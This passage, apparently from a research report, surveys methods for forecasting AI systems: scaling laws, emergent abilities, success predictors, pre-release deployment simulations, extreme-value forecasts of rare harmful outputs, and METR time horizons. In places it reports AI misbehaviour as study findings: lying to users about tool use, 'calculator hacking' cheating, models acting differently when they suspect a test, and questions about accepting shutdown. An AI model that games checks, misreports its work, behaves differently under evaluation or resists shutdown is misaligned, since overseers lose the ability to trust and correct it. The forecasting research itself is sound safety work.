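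Lourie and colleagues then tried to answer a design question that had once taken the field nearly three years to settle. Language models contain normalisation layers, which keep their internal numbers within a manageable range, and these can come before or after each main processing step. Models with the layers placed before were easier to tune and had lower loss at the sizes tested. The forecast for larger models depended on whether the two designs were assumed to have the same E. If they were, "before" stayed ahead at every size, but if each had its own E, "after" eventually overtook it. Lourie and colleagues chose "before", which is now standard practice, because they trusted the curves most near the sizes they had tested.

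### OpenAI's forecasts for GPT-4

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes a forecast that extrapolated much further. The company fitted a simpler formula, L = aC^b + c, where C is computing power, b is negative and c corresponds to E. Every run in the fit used at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computing power. OpenAI made the forecast shortly after the main run began, without using any of its early results, and the final loss was very close to the prediction. It measured the loss on its own code, which it had excluded from the training data.

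OpenAI also predicted part of GPT-4's performance on HumanEval, a test of writing short Python programs. For each problem, it estimated the pass rate, the share of a model's attempts that worked. The average logarithm of this rate followed a smooth curve as computing power grew. OpenAI left out the 15 hardest problems, sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty and registered its predictions before training finished. For the third-easiest group, a curve fitted to models trained with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's computing power predicted its performance very accurately. Predictions for most of the other groups were almost as accurate, but GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group.

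This method works only if the small models sometimes succeed. If a small model solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts and a slightly larger one solves it five times, researchers can extend the trend to a large model. The method therefore can't predict entirely new abilities, because the small models never solve the problems that require them.

OpenAI named one task, Hindsight Neglect, on which performance remained hard to predict. In this task, a model has to judge whether a bet was sensible when it was made, even if it turned out badly. Larger models had been getting worse at this, so the trend suggested that GPT-4 would do badly, but it got nearly everything right. The published forecasts did not cover the professional exams on which GPT-4 made some of its largest gains. On a simulated bar exam, for example, its predecessor GPT-3.5 scored around the 10th percentile of human candidates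 and GPT-4 around the 90th.

Outsiders cannot repeat the calculation because OpenAI kept the model's size and computing power secret. The loss forecast is still strong evidence, since the company made it before knowing the result.

### Emergent abilities and the scoring dispute

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Wei, Tay and colleagues collected dozens of cases in which trends from small models would have misled a forecaster. They call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. Scores on tests of such an ability stay near the level of random guessing until models reach a certain size, then rise well above that level.

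One case is Word in Context, a test in which a model must decide whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 did no better than chance. Its developers suspected that its design or training method was at fault and suggested trying a model that reads text in both directions. Google's PaLM kept GPT-3's basic design and later scored well above chance at 540 billion parameters, but not at 62 billion. GPT-3's developers had been wrong to suspect the design, since a large enough model could do the task without changing it.

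The size at which an ability appears can also change from one family of models to the next. Google researchers found that training models to follow written instructions made those with 8 billion parameters or fewer worse at new tasks, and helped only those with about 100 billion. Other researchers soon got the benefit in smaller models of a different design.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, replied that harsh scoring creates many of the jumps. Suppose that an answer is ten tokens long and earns a point only if every token is right. If a model gets each token right with probability *p*, and errors are independent, the chance of a perfect answer is *p* to the power 10:

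| Chance that each token is right | Average number right out of ten | Chance that all ten are right |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 0.1% |
| 80% | 8 | 11% |
| 95% | 9.5 | 60% |

Accuracy per token rises steadily from 50% to 95%, while the score stays near zero for a long time and then rises sharply. That sharp rise will surprise forecasters who look only at the score, but they can predict it if they measure accuracy per token, extend that trend and calculate the score from it.

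Schaeffer and colleagues showed that this happens with three-digit addition, a standard example of emergence. When they gave partial credit for nearly correct answers, the models improved smoothly with size, according to CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University. The researchers could then calculate the sudden rise in fully correct answers from the partial-credit scores. A committee of the US House of Representatives wrote that "rigorous statistical analysis" had debunked emergent abilities.

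That claim was too strong, and Wei and colleagues had already anticipated part of the reply. They had warned that scoring without partial credit could disguise gradual progress. On six emergent tasks, they had also found that small models gave correct answers more and more probability while their scores stayed flat, but they could not use this to predict the size at which scores would rise. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of the field, points out that whether an ability still counts as emergent if a finer measure rises smoothly is partly a question of definition.

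Harsh scoring of long answers cannot explain jumps on multiple-choice tests, where the answer is a single letter. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) reports results on MMLU and C-Eval, a similar exam in Chinese, using two finer measures than the number of correct answers: the probability the model assigned to the correct option and a version of the Brier score. Both still improved abruptly once the model's loss fell below a certain level.

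*Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024) traces the unpredictability of multiple-choice scores to the probability that models put on the wrong options. Suppose a small model gives the right option a probability of 2% and a wrong one 1%, with the rest spread over text that is not among the options. A larger model gives them 6% and 8%. The larger model has tripled the probability of the right option but now gets the question wrong. To predict the score, a forecaster must therefore predict the probabilities of the wrong options as well.

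Schaeffer and colleagues devised their smooth measures after other researchers had found the jumps. CSET points out that it would be hard to devise such measures in advance for the abilities that worry governments. In one RAND Corporation experiment, groups of researchers spent hundreds of hours writing and scoring plans for biological attacks, to find out whether language models gave any real help. There is no obvious way to give partial credit for such plans and so track steady progress from small models to large ones. The all-or-nothing score is also often the one that matters, because a program that is 95% correct may not run at all.

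### From loss to test scores

A simpler approach is to assume that models will keep improving quickly on the tasks where they have recently improved quickly. *Is AI Progress Impossible To Predict?*, a 2022 post on the forum LessWrong, tested this assumption with published results for Gopher, Chinchilla and PaLM. For each task, it compared the gain from a small model to a medium one with the gain from the medium model to a large one. The correlation was close to zero on almost every set of tasks. For PaLM, the first gain accounted for only 4% of the variation in the second.

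Readers objected that the data was very noisy because many tasks had only about 100 questions and the smallest models were mostly guessing. Noise also pushes the correlation between successive gains down, because the medium model's score affects both gains. Suppose a task's true scores are 30%, 50% and 70%, so both gains are 20 points. If the medium model gets lucky and scores 55%, the gains become 25 and 15 points. A correlation near zero could therefore mean that gains did tend to persist, but noise cancelled out the effect. The author thought it unlikely that the two would cancel so exactly every time. Either way, a forecaster with only these scores could have said little about which tasks would improve most in the next model.

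Most researchers now predict the large model's loss from its size and data, and then predict its test scores from that loss. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, examined how often the second step works. ("Downstream" tasks are the things people want a model to do, as opposed to predicting text.) They looked for a simple, smooth relationship between loss and score on 46 tasks from an earlier study, and found one on only 18 (39%). On the others, scores either fell as models improved, rose and then fell, jumped suddenly, varied too much to show a clear curve, or had no trend.

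Even the smooth relationships depended on details of the experiment. To compare two models trained on different collections of text, researchers have to measure the loss of both models on a third collection. For one question-answering task, switching the third collection from web pages to computer code reversed which training text looked better. Lourie, Hu and Cho also compared ten tasks from two studies, and for three of the tasks the trend looked markedly different between the studies. Scores on a test of common-sense questions rose and fell in one study but followed a clean curve in the other, which used a different number of answer choices.

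The 39% figure describes one set of tasks and models, so it shouldn't be read as the share of all abilities that are predictable. Lourie, Hu and Cho allow that better methods may raise it. But *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026), which proposes replacing fixed formulas with a more flexible method, still describes reliable prediction of downstream scores as a challenge, because tasks behave so differently as models grow.

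A 2026 study by Lourie and colleagues reports that models trained on the same text tend to have equal abilities when they have equal loss, even if they differ in size or design. A developer choosing between two designs can then pick the one that reaches a given loss with less compute, without knowing what abilities the model will have. This is enough for an engineer who wants a better model, but a safety team learns very little about whether the model will be able to write malicious software. The rule no longer applies if the developer changes the training text.

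All these laws concern pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Developers then often use reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behavior that earned a reward. The Chinchilla formula has no term for this later stage. The omission mattered little for GPT-4, because OpenAI found that the model's exam results came mainly from pre-training and that reinforcement learning from human feedback hardly changed them. It matters more for newer reasoning models, which get much of their skill at multi-step problems from large-scale reinforcement learning.

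Forecasting reinforcement learning also requires a curve of a different shape, because a success rate cannot exceed 100% and may level off well below that. Forecasters have to estimate this ceiling from the early part of a run, when curves with quite different ceilings can look alike. Estimating E from small models is difficult for the same reason.

### Forecasting when an ability will appear

A forecaster can also watch a single model during training for early signs of an ability, instead of comparing small models with large ones. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (Howe, 2026) tested whether such signs can predict the training step at which the ability will appear. Howe scored each method by its lead time, the number of steps between the alarm and the ability's appearance, and by its false alarms in runs where the ability never appears.

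The study starts with 466 runs in which very small networks learned either a kind of arithmetic or how to recognise handwritten digits. Such networks can memorise their training examples and then, much later, suddenly begin to handle new ones, which researchers call grokking. Howe's changes to the training method shifted the onset of grokking by a factor of up to 100.

While training conditions stayed the same, a method that combined several signals worked well on the digit networks. Its median lead time was 10,400 steps, or 60% of the delay before the ability appeared, with no alarms in runs where the network had learned the wrong structure. Most of the methods failed when conditions changed:

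- An alarm based on the overall size of the network's parameters had worked under the original conditions. Its median lead time fell to zero when Howe held that size fixed, because the alarm had been tracking something that no longer varied.
- The method with several signals failed too. The signals that had prevented false alarms were the ones that the new conditions disrupted.
- Thresholds fitted to the arithmetic networks did not work for the digit networks, or the other way round.
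- A method that needed no information about the correct answers gave a lead of 34,200 steps at first. In a fresh test it raised false alarms, and it turned out to be detecting mainly the changes that Howe had made to the training.

A simple probe of what the network had learned still gave warning 4,400 to 16,400 steps ahead under the new conditions, but it was prone to false alarms. The best compromise combined this probe with a limit on parameter size that Howe took from earlier experiments on how grokking works. It gave warning 12,400 steps ahead and missed no events. On the arithmetic networks, however, no method could keep false alarms to 5%. Networks that never acquired the ability showed more signs of progress than successful ones did just before acquiring it.

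Howe then studied the ability of 118 small language models to copy a pattern from earlier in a text. If "Maria Lopez" has appeared once and "Maria" comes up again, a model with this ability predicts "Lopez". *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (Kendiukhov, 2025) describes the two parts involved. A "previous-token head" links each word to the one before it, and an "induction head" uses those links to find what followed "Maria" last time. The previous-token head forms first, so Howe used its appearance as the warning sign.

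In 30 models that differed only in their random starting values, the ability appeared between steps 5,650 and 7,400. The alarm came a median of 975 steps before the ability appeared, or about 15% of the training needed to reach it, and the models set off the alarm in almost exactly the order in which they later acquired the ability. An alarm based on the loss predicted that order equally well but came only 50 steps ahead, so it mostly detected a change already under way. Howe also trained 15 models that could not acquire the ability, either because their training text contained no repetition or because they had too few layers. None of them set off the alarm.

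For the blind tests, Howe published the rule before training any of the new models. The ability had to appear between 825 and 1,125 steps after the alarm. The rule held for all 10 wider models trained on less repetitive text, and for 9 of 10 models trained on a different artificial language. Six further models that could not learn to copy produced no false alarms.

Howe then tried to break the rule and succeeded in two ways. The first was to use a language where knowing the previous word was useful for its own sake. The previous-token head then formed in every model, and the alarm went off in all 10 models that could not acquire the ability. Requiring early signs of copying as well removed these false alarms. The second was to halve the learning rate, which more than doubled the number of steps between alarm and event, so a fixed gap no longer worked. Across 80 runs, the alarm had typically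 come 84% of the way to the event, so Howe instead predicted that the event would come at 1.11 to 1.36 times the step of the alarm. This held in all 5 runs of a third blind test, at a new learning rate.

The new rule's five-out-of-five record is less impressive than it sounds, because its window is much wider. For an alarm at step 5,000, the window is 1,250 steps, compared with 300 under the old rule. Howe also worked alone and registered the predictions in a personal code repository rather than with a third party. But the blind tests put the forecasts at real risk of failing, which few earlier studies of warning signs had done.

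In all seven publicly released series of language models that Howe checked, the previous-token head appeared before copying. Five of these series learned to copy after the same amount of text, so Howe could not use them to test whether the alarm distinguishes one run from another. To use the method on a dangerous ability, a company would have to know which internal change comes before it, and nobody knows this for most such abilities. The company would also need models that cannot acquire the ability, to measure false alarms, but it usually trains only one model at full size.

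## Tests of finished systems: predicting behaviour within a defined range of use

Once developers have trained a model, they can test it instead of extrapolating from smaller ones. They still have to forecast how it will behave on untried inputs, which may number in the billions. They can predict whether it will succeed on each input, estimate how often it will fail, limit the conditions in which people use it or, for some software, prove that certain failures cannot happen. These methods all give bounded forecasts, which hold only within a scope that users may leave without noticing.

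### Predicting success on each question

DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, scored 79.8% on AIME, an American mathematics competition. An average like this doesn't help a user guess which problems a system will get wrong. An assessor is a separate model that estimates a system's chance of success on a given item before the system runs.

Most assessors work from the text of the question. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, instead rated questions by the abilities they demand:

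1. They wrote 18 rubrics, each for one kind of demand, such as logical reasoning, knowledge of the social sciences or understanding other people's minds. Each rubric describes levels from 0 to "5 or above", with examples.
2. A language model applied the rubrics to 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks (standard tests). It also rated how hard each answer would be to guess. The researchers compared its ratings with those of human raters.
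3. Fifteen language models answered all the questions.
4. For each model, the researchers trained a random forest, a program that combines many simple decision trees, to predict success from the 19 ratings.

In one well-known puzzle, Anne moves Sally's marble without Sally knowing, and the solver has to say where Sally will look for it. This puzzle might rate 4 for understanding minds and 0 for quantitative reasoning. Some ratings capture difficulty that has little to do with ability. For example, there is a rubric for "volume" because ten easy sums in one question are harder to get entirely right than one.

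The same ratings give each model an ability profile. Its ability in logical reasoning, for example, is the level of demand at which it succeeds half the time. A model with an ability of 4 in logical reasoning and 2 in social science will probably fail a question that demands 1 in logical reasoning and 4 in social science. The ratings also explain the predicted failure, because the question's social science demand exceeds the model's ability.

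Zhou and colleagues measured accuracy by AUROC. This is the chance that, given one randomly chosen question that the model got right and one that it got wrong, the assessor gave the first a higher probability of success. A coin toss would score 0.5 and a perfect assessor 1. The table also gives the calibration error (in brackets), which is the average gap between stated probabilities and actual success rates.

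| Assessor | Familiar tasks | New tasks | New benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand ratings | 0.84 (0.01) | 0.81 (0.02) | 0.75 (0.04) |
| Language model trained on the question text | 0.84 (0.04) | 0.79 (0.08) | 0.69 (0.12) |
| Average of word meanings in the question | 0.81 (0.03) | 0.74 (0.05) | 0.48 (0.11) |

On familiar tasks, the demand ratings ranked questions no better than a language model that took 300 hours to train on a graphics processor, but they did better than the model on unfamiliar tasks. The assessor based on word meanings did worse than chance on new benchmarks, probably because it had learned which topics were associated with success in the old ones.

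Even the demand ratings lost accuracy, mostly for reasoning models. The AUROC for OpenAI's o1 fell from 0.85 on familiar tasks to 0.71 on new benchmarks, while GPT-4o's only fell from 0.88 to 0.83. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the 20 benchmarks cover too few combinations of demands and too few questions were hard enough for the best models. The second problem must be worse now, since today's models would fail far fewer of these questions, leaving an assessor little to learn from.

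Microsoft's *ADeLe*, a summary for a wider audience, reports that the predictions were about 88% accurate for models such as GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-405B. The closest figures in the paper are AUROCs of 0.88 and 0.87, both on familiar tasks. An AUROC isn't a percentage of correct predictions, and any such percentage should be compared with a baseline. GPT-4o answered 71% of the questions correctly, so always predicting success would have been right 71% of the time.

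### Hard tasks and strong agents

AI agents, which work through many steps with tools such as a web browser or a command line, are more expensive to test than models that answer questions. Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Psychometrics*, predicted the success of coding agents with item response theory, a method that examiners use to mark tests such as the SAT. Every agent gets an ability and every task a difficulty, on the same scale:

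chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

The chance of success is 50% when ability equals difficulty and 73% when ability is one point higher. Ge and colleagues also split an agent's ability into a part for the language model and a part for its scaffold, the software that gives the model its tools and instructions. This let them forecast the results of new pairings of known models and known scaffolds very well, with AUROCs of 0.93 and 0.92 on two benchmarks.

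New tasks were harder to forecast. On four coding benchmarks, the AUROC was between 0.76 and 0.84, compared with 0.66 to 0.73 for a baseline that used only each agent's average success rate. When Ge and colleagues held out a whole benchmark, their best results were 0.70 and 0.74. Their predictor also read the correct solution to each task and the tests that the solution had to pass, which a customer with an unsolved bug would not have. When it read only the problem description, its AUROC on SWE-bench Verified, a popular set of real software bugs, fell from about 0.84 to 0.79.

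These scores may also make the forecasts look better than they are. Krsteski and Meyer (2026), in *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts*, collected results for 497 agents on 5,230 tasks from 17 benchmarks. They tested a predictor that gave every task the same difficulty. Its AUROC was 0.72, because strong agents succeed more often than weak ones and the formula already includes each agent's ability. Giving each task the average difficulty of its benchmark raised the AUROC to 0.81, even though all tasks within a benchmark still had the same predicted difficulty.

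Krsteski and Meyer therefore tested how well a predictor could rank the tasks within each benchmark. They measured this with a rank correlation, which is 0 for a random order and 1 for a perfect one. Their best predictor reached 0.40 when trained on other tasks from the same benchmarks, and 0.23 on benchmarks it had never seen. These rankings could give a designer some help in sorting draft tasks with little effort, but a company could hardly rely on them to decide which jobs to give an agent.

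Only half of this criticism applies to the demand ratings. Zhou and colleagues calculated a separate AUROC for each model, so differences between strong and weak models can't inflate it, but differences between easy and hard benchmarks still can. This may partly explain why the scores fell when whole benchmarks were new.

Some developers use programs that watch an agent at work and try to predict whether it will fail. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) reports that a predictor that sees only the task, before the agent starts, reaches an AUROC of 0.84 on SWE-bench Verified, which is within the range reported for systems that rely heavily on watching the agent's steps. Those systems may therefore just be identifying hard tasks. That would help a company decide whether to attempt a task, but not whether to stop a particular attempt halfway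 through.

### Counting failures before release

For a safety team, the failure rate over millions of uses often matters more than the result of any single use. If a system fails dangerously once in a million uses on average, the chance of seeing even one failure in 1,000 tests is 0.1%. Over ten million uses, the expected number of failures is ten, and the chance of having none is about 1 in 22,000.

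A clean test record therefore proves little. If the true failure rate were 0.3%, 1,000 tests would still produce no failures about 5% of the time, while ten million uses would produce about 30,000. The company would need about three million tests to have a 95% chance of seeing a one-in-a-million failure.

Common failures are easier to count, provided that the tests resemble real use. Many safety tests don't, because their writers pick difficult or hostile prompts. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes an alternative that OpenAI tried on its GPT-5 series. The researchers took real, de-identified ChatGPT conversations with the previous model and cut each one off after a user message. The new model then wrote the next reply. Another model checked the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as sexual content or lying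 to the user about tool use. After release, OpenAI ran the same checks on real conversations with the new model.

For GPT-5.4, the researchers fixed their predictions before looking at the results. Across several releases, the predicted rates were usually within a factor of two to five of the actual rates. When the rate of a kind of misbehaviour changed by at least half, the method predicted the direction of the change correctly 84% of the time. For the kinds that OpenAI's usual test of difficult prompts also covers, the method was right 92% of the time and the usual test 54%.

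Williams and colleagues had registered the hypothesis that their simulation's forecasts would beat a "no change" baseline, which repeated the previous model's rates. The forecasts were better on 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour, but not on average. They beat the baseline on 8 of the 11 kinds whose rate had changed by a factor of 1.5 or more, and on 3 of the other 9. Safety teams care most about the changes, so the method may be more useful than its average suggests, although they don't know in advance which rates will change.

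The largest error was for a form of cheating that OpenAI calls calculator hacking, which was forecast at 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies but occurred at a rate of 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. Williams and colleagues traced most of their large errors to differences between the simulated environment and the real product, especially in the tools, and fewer to changes in what users asked for. Without the simulation errors, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

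### Extrapolating to rarer failures

Counting failures directly stops working when they are rare enough. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) notes this limit in OpenAI's simulations. It also explains that searching for bad prompts doesn't solve the problem, because a search can show that a failure is possible but not how often ordinary use will trigger it.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimate the risk from near misses. A language model partly chooses its words at random, so a prompt that it refuses today might get a harmful answer on the thousandth attempt. Jones and colleagues call the chance of a bad answer to a given prompt its elicitation probability. It can be measured even when every answer in the test was harmless. Their method has five steps:

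1. Collect a sample of prompts, say 1,000, of the kind that users will send.
2. Estimate the elicitation probability *p* of each one, either by asking many times or by calculating the chance of a particular bad answer from the model's probabilities for each word.
3. Convert each *p* into a score, −log(−log *p*), which spreads out the tiny probabilities.
4. Take the ten highest scores. For each, plot the score against the logarithm of the share of prompts that score at least as high, and fit a straight line.
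5. Extend the line to the share that matters. For a million uses, this is the score that one prompt in a million exceeds.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that engineers use to estimate the height of a once-in-a-century flood from a few decades of records. Under fairly general conditions, the highest values in a large sample follow one of three patterns. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel pattern, in which the points fall on a straight line.

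Suppose that the worst prompt in a hundred has an elicitation probability of one in a million, or 10^−6, and the worst in a thousand has 10^−4. The exponent has shrunk by a third. On the straight line, it shrinks by another third with every tenfold increase in the number of prompts:

| Number of prompts | Elicitation probability of the worst one | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 | Test |
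| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | Test |
| 10,000 | 1 in 460 | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 1 in 60 | Forecast |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 15 | Forecast |
| 10,000,000 | 1 in 6 | Forecast |

So a developer who saw no bad answers in 1,000 tests would learn that ten million prompts probably include one that produces a bad answer in one attempt out of six.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on Anthropic's Claude models, with prompts that asked for dangerous chemical and biological information. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the worst of 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the truth 86% of the time. Over all combinations of sample sizes and models, the share was 72%, but some misses were very large, and the average error was a factor of about 50. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores instead of a straight line to the top ten, was off by a factor of about 250 on average.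 Its forecasts were also too low 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the straight line. Forecasts that are too low are the dangerous ones because they make a model look safer than it is.

The forecasts of how often prompts would pass a given danger level were better, typically wrong by a factor of six or seven, while the bell curve was wrong by a factor of thousands. That may be accurate enough for a safety team that needs to know whether something will happen about once a year or about once an hour, though the error is large by the standards of the scaling laws for loss.

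This assumes that the test prompts and the later prompts are of the same kind. Jones and colleagues did not study what happens otherwise, and they warn that attackers will adapt. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) examines a subtler danger. If one prompt in a hundred million makes a model likely to comply with a harmful request, a test of a million prompts would probably contain none of these, while ten billion uses would contain about a hundred. If those prompts are of a different kind from the rest, such as messages in a rare code, the ten highest test scores carry no information about them, and the line may fit the test perfectly but still be far too low.

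This happens with real prompts too. Schwarzer and Niekum took messages marked as toxic from a public collection of chatbot conversations and forecast the chance that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven language models they tried. In an example they chose to show a large error, it was too low by a factor of about 60.

They propose changing the model rather than the forecasting method. During training, they repeatedly split the prompts into a small test set and a large "deployment" set, and adjusted the model so that a forecast from the test set matched the result on the deployment set. They allowed only adjustments that lowered a prompt's risk, because a model can also become more predictable by becoming more dangerous. In a toy game where the model had to keep a password secret, this reduced the forecast's squared error by a factor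 of about 60. On the toxic prompts, with a gentler version of the training for one small model, the typical improvement was a factor of about three. The approach is promising, but nobody has shown that it works for kinds of prompt that are missing from the training set as well as the test set.

### Limiting the conditions of use

Makers of self-driving cars deal with unfamiliar conditions partly by keeping the cars out of them. A car's operational design domain is the set of conditions in which its makers intend it to drive itself, such as certain streets, speeds, times of day and weather. Outside this domain, the car should not start the trip, or should hand over to a human driver or pull over. The makers then need to forecast its safety only within the domain, and can concentrate their tests there.

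Suppose a driverless taxi has a serious failure on one trip in 1,000 in fog and one in 100,000 in clear weather, and 5% of trips are foggy. Overall, it has about 6 serious failures per 100,000 trips. Its makers could promise a rate of 1 in 100,000 by keeping it parked in fog, but it would then refuse one customer in twenty. It would also have to detect fog reliably. If it set out on a tenth of the foggy trips by mistake, the rate would be about 1.5 in 100,000, which is 50% higher than promised.

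Even a prediction limited to clear weather needs a lot of evidence. To be 95% confident that serious failures happen on no more than 1 in 100,000 clear-weather trips, the makers would need about 300,000 such trips in a row without one. A record from one city is also weak evidence about another with different roads and driving habits, and after a major software update the old record describes a different system. A car that drives only in good weather on familiar streets should have fewer accidents than the average human driver, who also drives on icy country roads at night, so a fair comparison would be with people driving on the same streets in the same weather.

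Human takeover is not always a good substitute for a clear limit on a system's use. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* argues that asking a person to take over in difficult conditions can make matters worse if the person can't tell early enough when those conditions are coming. The paper defines safe operation using a rejection rule, under which a system declines a task when the estimated chance of harm passes a threshold. An assessor can supply the estimate, as in the earlier experiment where a small program filtered out the tasks that GPT-3 would almost certainly fail.

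Such limits are much harder to draw around a chatbot. Developers can describe streets and weather in advance, but users can type anything, and a harmless question about medicine may differ from a dangerous one by a few words. Companies limit chatbots in cruder ways, by blocking some topics, restricting which tools an agent may use, or running filters that try to predict whether the answer to a prompt would break the rules. These filters are themselves AI systems, and their failure rates also depend on what users send.

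### Proving that a failure cannot happen

Formal verification gives the strongest forecasts about software. Engineers state a property mathematically and prove that the program has it for every permitted input. A small, trusted program checks each step of the proof.

The specification for a program that returns the larger of two numbers might be that the result is at least as large as both numbers and equal to one of them. If the program is "return the first number if it is larger, otherwise return the second", a proof needs to cover only two cases. With numbers of 64 binary digits, there are about 3 × 10^38 possible pairs, so nobody could test them all. But a proof shows only that the program meets its specification. If the engineer forgets to require that the result equal one of the two numbers, a program that always returns the largest number the computer can store will pass.

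Formal software verification used to be extremely slow. According to Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026), verifying seL4, the central part of an operating system, took 20 person-years. In a joint project by Anthropic and Theorem, Anthropic's model Claude wrote machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries. In some cases it first had to fix bugs it had found.

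Every proof about software has a limited scope. Suppose engineers prove that a program doing one thing at a time cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. The chance of such a crash on those inputs is then zero, provided the mathematical description of the software and its surroundings is accurate. The proof doesn't cover larger inputs, versions of the program that do several things at once, or other kinds of error.

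Engineers could probably produce a similar proof that the software running a language model does its arithmetic correctly, because most of it consists of multiplication and addition. But this wouldn't prove that the model will never behave badly, since the same proof would apply to a model that gives good medical advice and to one that gives deadly advice. The two models differ in their billions of parameters, which no engineer wrote. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn". They survey attempts to work out what the parameters do, and conclude that developers still don't fully understand how models will behave in unfamiliar situations.

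Proof also requires an exact specification, and *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* gives the lack of one as a basic difficulty with general-purpose systems. Nobody has written a formula for "helpful" or "harmless". Some narrower properties can be stated exactly, such as never printing a certain password, but proving them for every input to a large model takes far too much computation.

Engineers can prove that the ordinary software around a model works as specified. For example, if an agent can write files only through a program that restricts it to one folder, a proof that the program enforces this restriction holds whatever the agent tries. This limits the damage the agent can do, but it is not a prediction of the agent's behaviour. The agent can still ruin everything in the folder.

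### Outside the tested range

The conditions of use can change even when the developer changes nothing. Williams and colleagues found that rates of misbehaviour often varied more from week to week while one model was in use than between that model and the next. Some of this variation may be due to OpenAI adjusting ChatGPT's instructions. Whatever the cause, a forecast that is right for the first week may be wrong by the tenth. Bellot and colleagues proved that when nothing is known about the change, past behaviour cannot rule out any decision.

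Models sometimes recognise that they are in a test and act differently, so a test can mislead even if its questions cover the right topics. Replaying real conversations reduces this problem. In OpenAI's study, models appeared to suspect a test about as rarely in the replays as in real use and much more often in traditional safety tests. Outside researchers can't see a company's private conversations. They can use public collections instead, but forecasts based on these were weaker.

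Agents are harder to replay than chatbots. A chatbot conversation can continue from saved text, but an agent may have to read a file that somebody has since deleted or search a website that has changed. OpenAI tried using a model to imitate the missing tools, with encouraging results.

Asking a model what it would do would take much less effort. Jones and colleagues did this in a second experiment, with multiple-choice questions such as whether to make a change that would temporarily shut the model down. They used a small sample of background instructions to forecast the highest chance of a bad answer under any of tens of thousands of other instructions. The forecasts were off by 5 percentage points on average, and by 14 points when no instructions in the sample had made the bad answer the more likely one. But Jones and colleagues warn that a model's answers to such questions might not reflect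 how it behaves when it has more freedom, so a developer who forecasts the answers very accurately could still be wrong about the model's behaviour.

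## Extrapolating measured trends in AI capability

Tests of a finished AI system reveal little about its successors, so researchers forecast those by measuring a series of models in the same way, plotting the results against release dates and extending the line. The best-known trend line comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and shows the length of the tasks that AI can complete. A forecast of METR's figure for December 2026 has a fixed measure and end date, but it is more open-ended than a forecast about one training run because it depends on models that nobody has built yet and METR has to change its tasks as models improve.

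### How METR measures a time horizon

A percentage score cannot rise above 100%, so it is a poor measure of growth over many years. Bloom, Broadley and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, METR's original study, used time instead. A model's 50% time horizon is the time that human experts typically need for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR measures it as follows:

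1. It collects tasks, mostly in software and research. The original 170 ranged from small steps in a programmer's work to machine-learning problems that take an expert about eight hours.
2. Skilled professionals attempt the tasks, and METR averages the times of those who succeed. For some tasks it has no successful attempt and estimates the time.
3. Each AI model attempts the same tasks.
4. For each model, METR fits an S-shaped curve to its successes and failures, with human time on the horizontal axis.
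5. The point where the curve crosses 50% is the model's time horizon.

The curve has the same form as the one that predicts coding agents' success from their ability and a task's difficulty, except that human time takes the place of difficulty:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−b × log₂(h/t)))

Here t is the time the task takes a person, h is the model's horizon, and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. A model with a one-hour horizon and b = 0.7 has an 80% chance of success on a 15-minute task, 67% on a half-hour task, 33% on a two-hour task, and 20% on a four-hour task.

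All this assumes that tasks which take people longer are also harder for AI. METR's summary of the study, published under the same title, reports that the time a task takes people strongly predicted whether a model would succeed at it. The pattern does not hold everywhere. In a note for METR, one of the study's main authors mentions a set of paid freelance programming jobs on which OpenAI found no correlation between a job's price and a model's success. Price should roughly reflect the hours involved, and he did not know why there was no correlation.

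The same note corrects some common misreadings. A five-hour horizon doesn't mean the model works for five hours, since AI usually finishes much faster than a person. It also doesn't mean a company can hand over every task shorter than five hours, because some tasks are worth automating only if the AI succeeds at least 98% of the time.

METR fits the trend only to models that were the best available when they came out. It plots the logarithm of each model's horizon against its release date and draws the best-fitting straight line. A straight line on this plot means exponential growth, and its slope gives the doubling time.

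### Doubling times and fitting periods

In March 2025, METR reported that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In August 2025, ryan_greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time at about 135 days for 2025, 185 days for 2024 and 210 days historically. He had previously seen reasonably good arguments for much faster growth, perhaps to a horizon of eight hours by that August. METR estimated the horizon of GPT-5, released that month, at a little over two hours.

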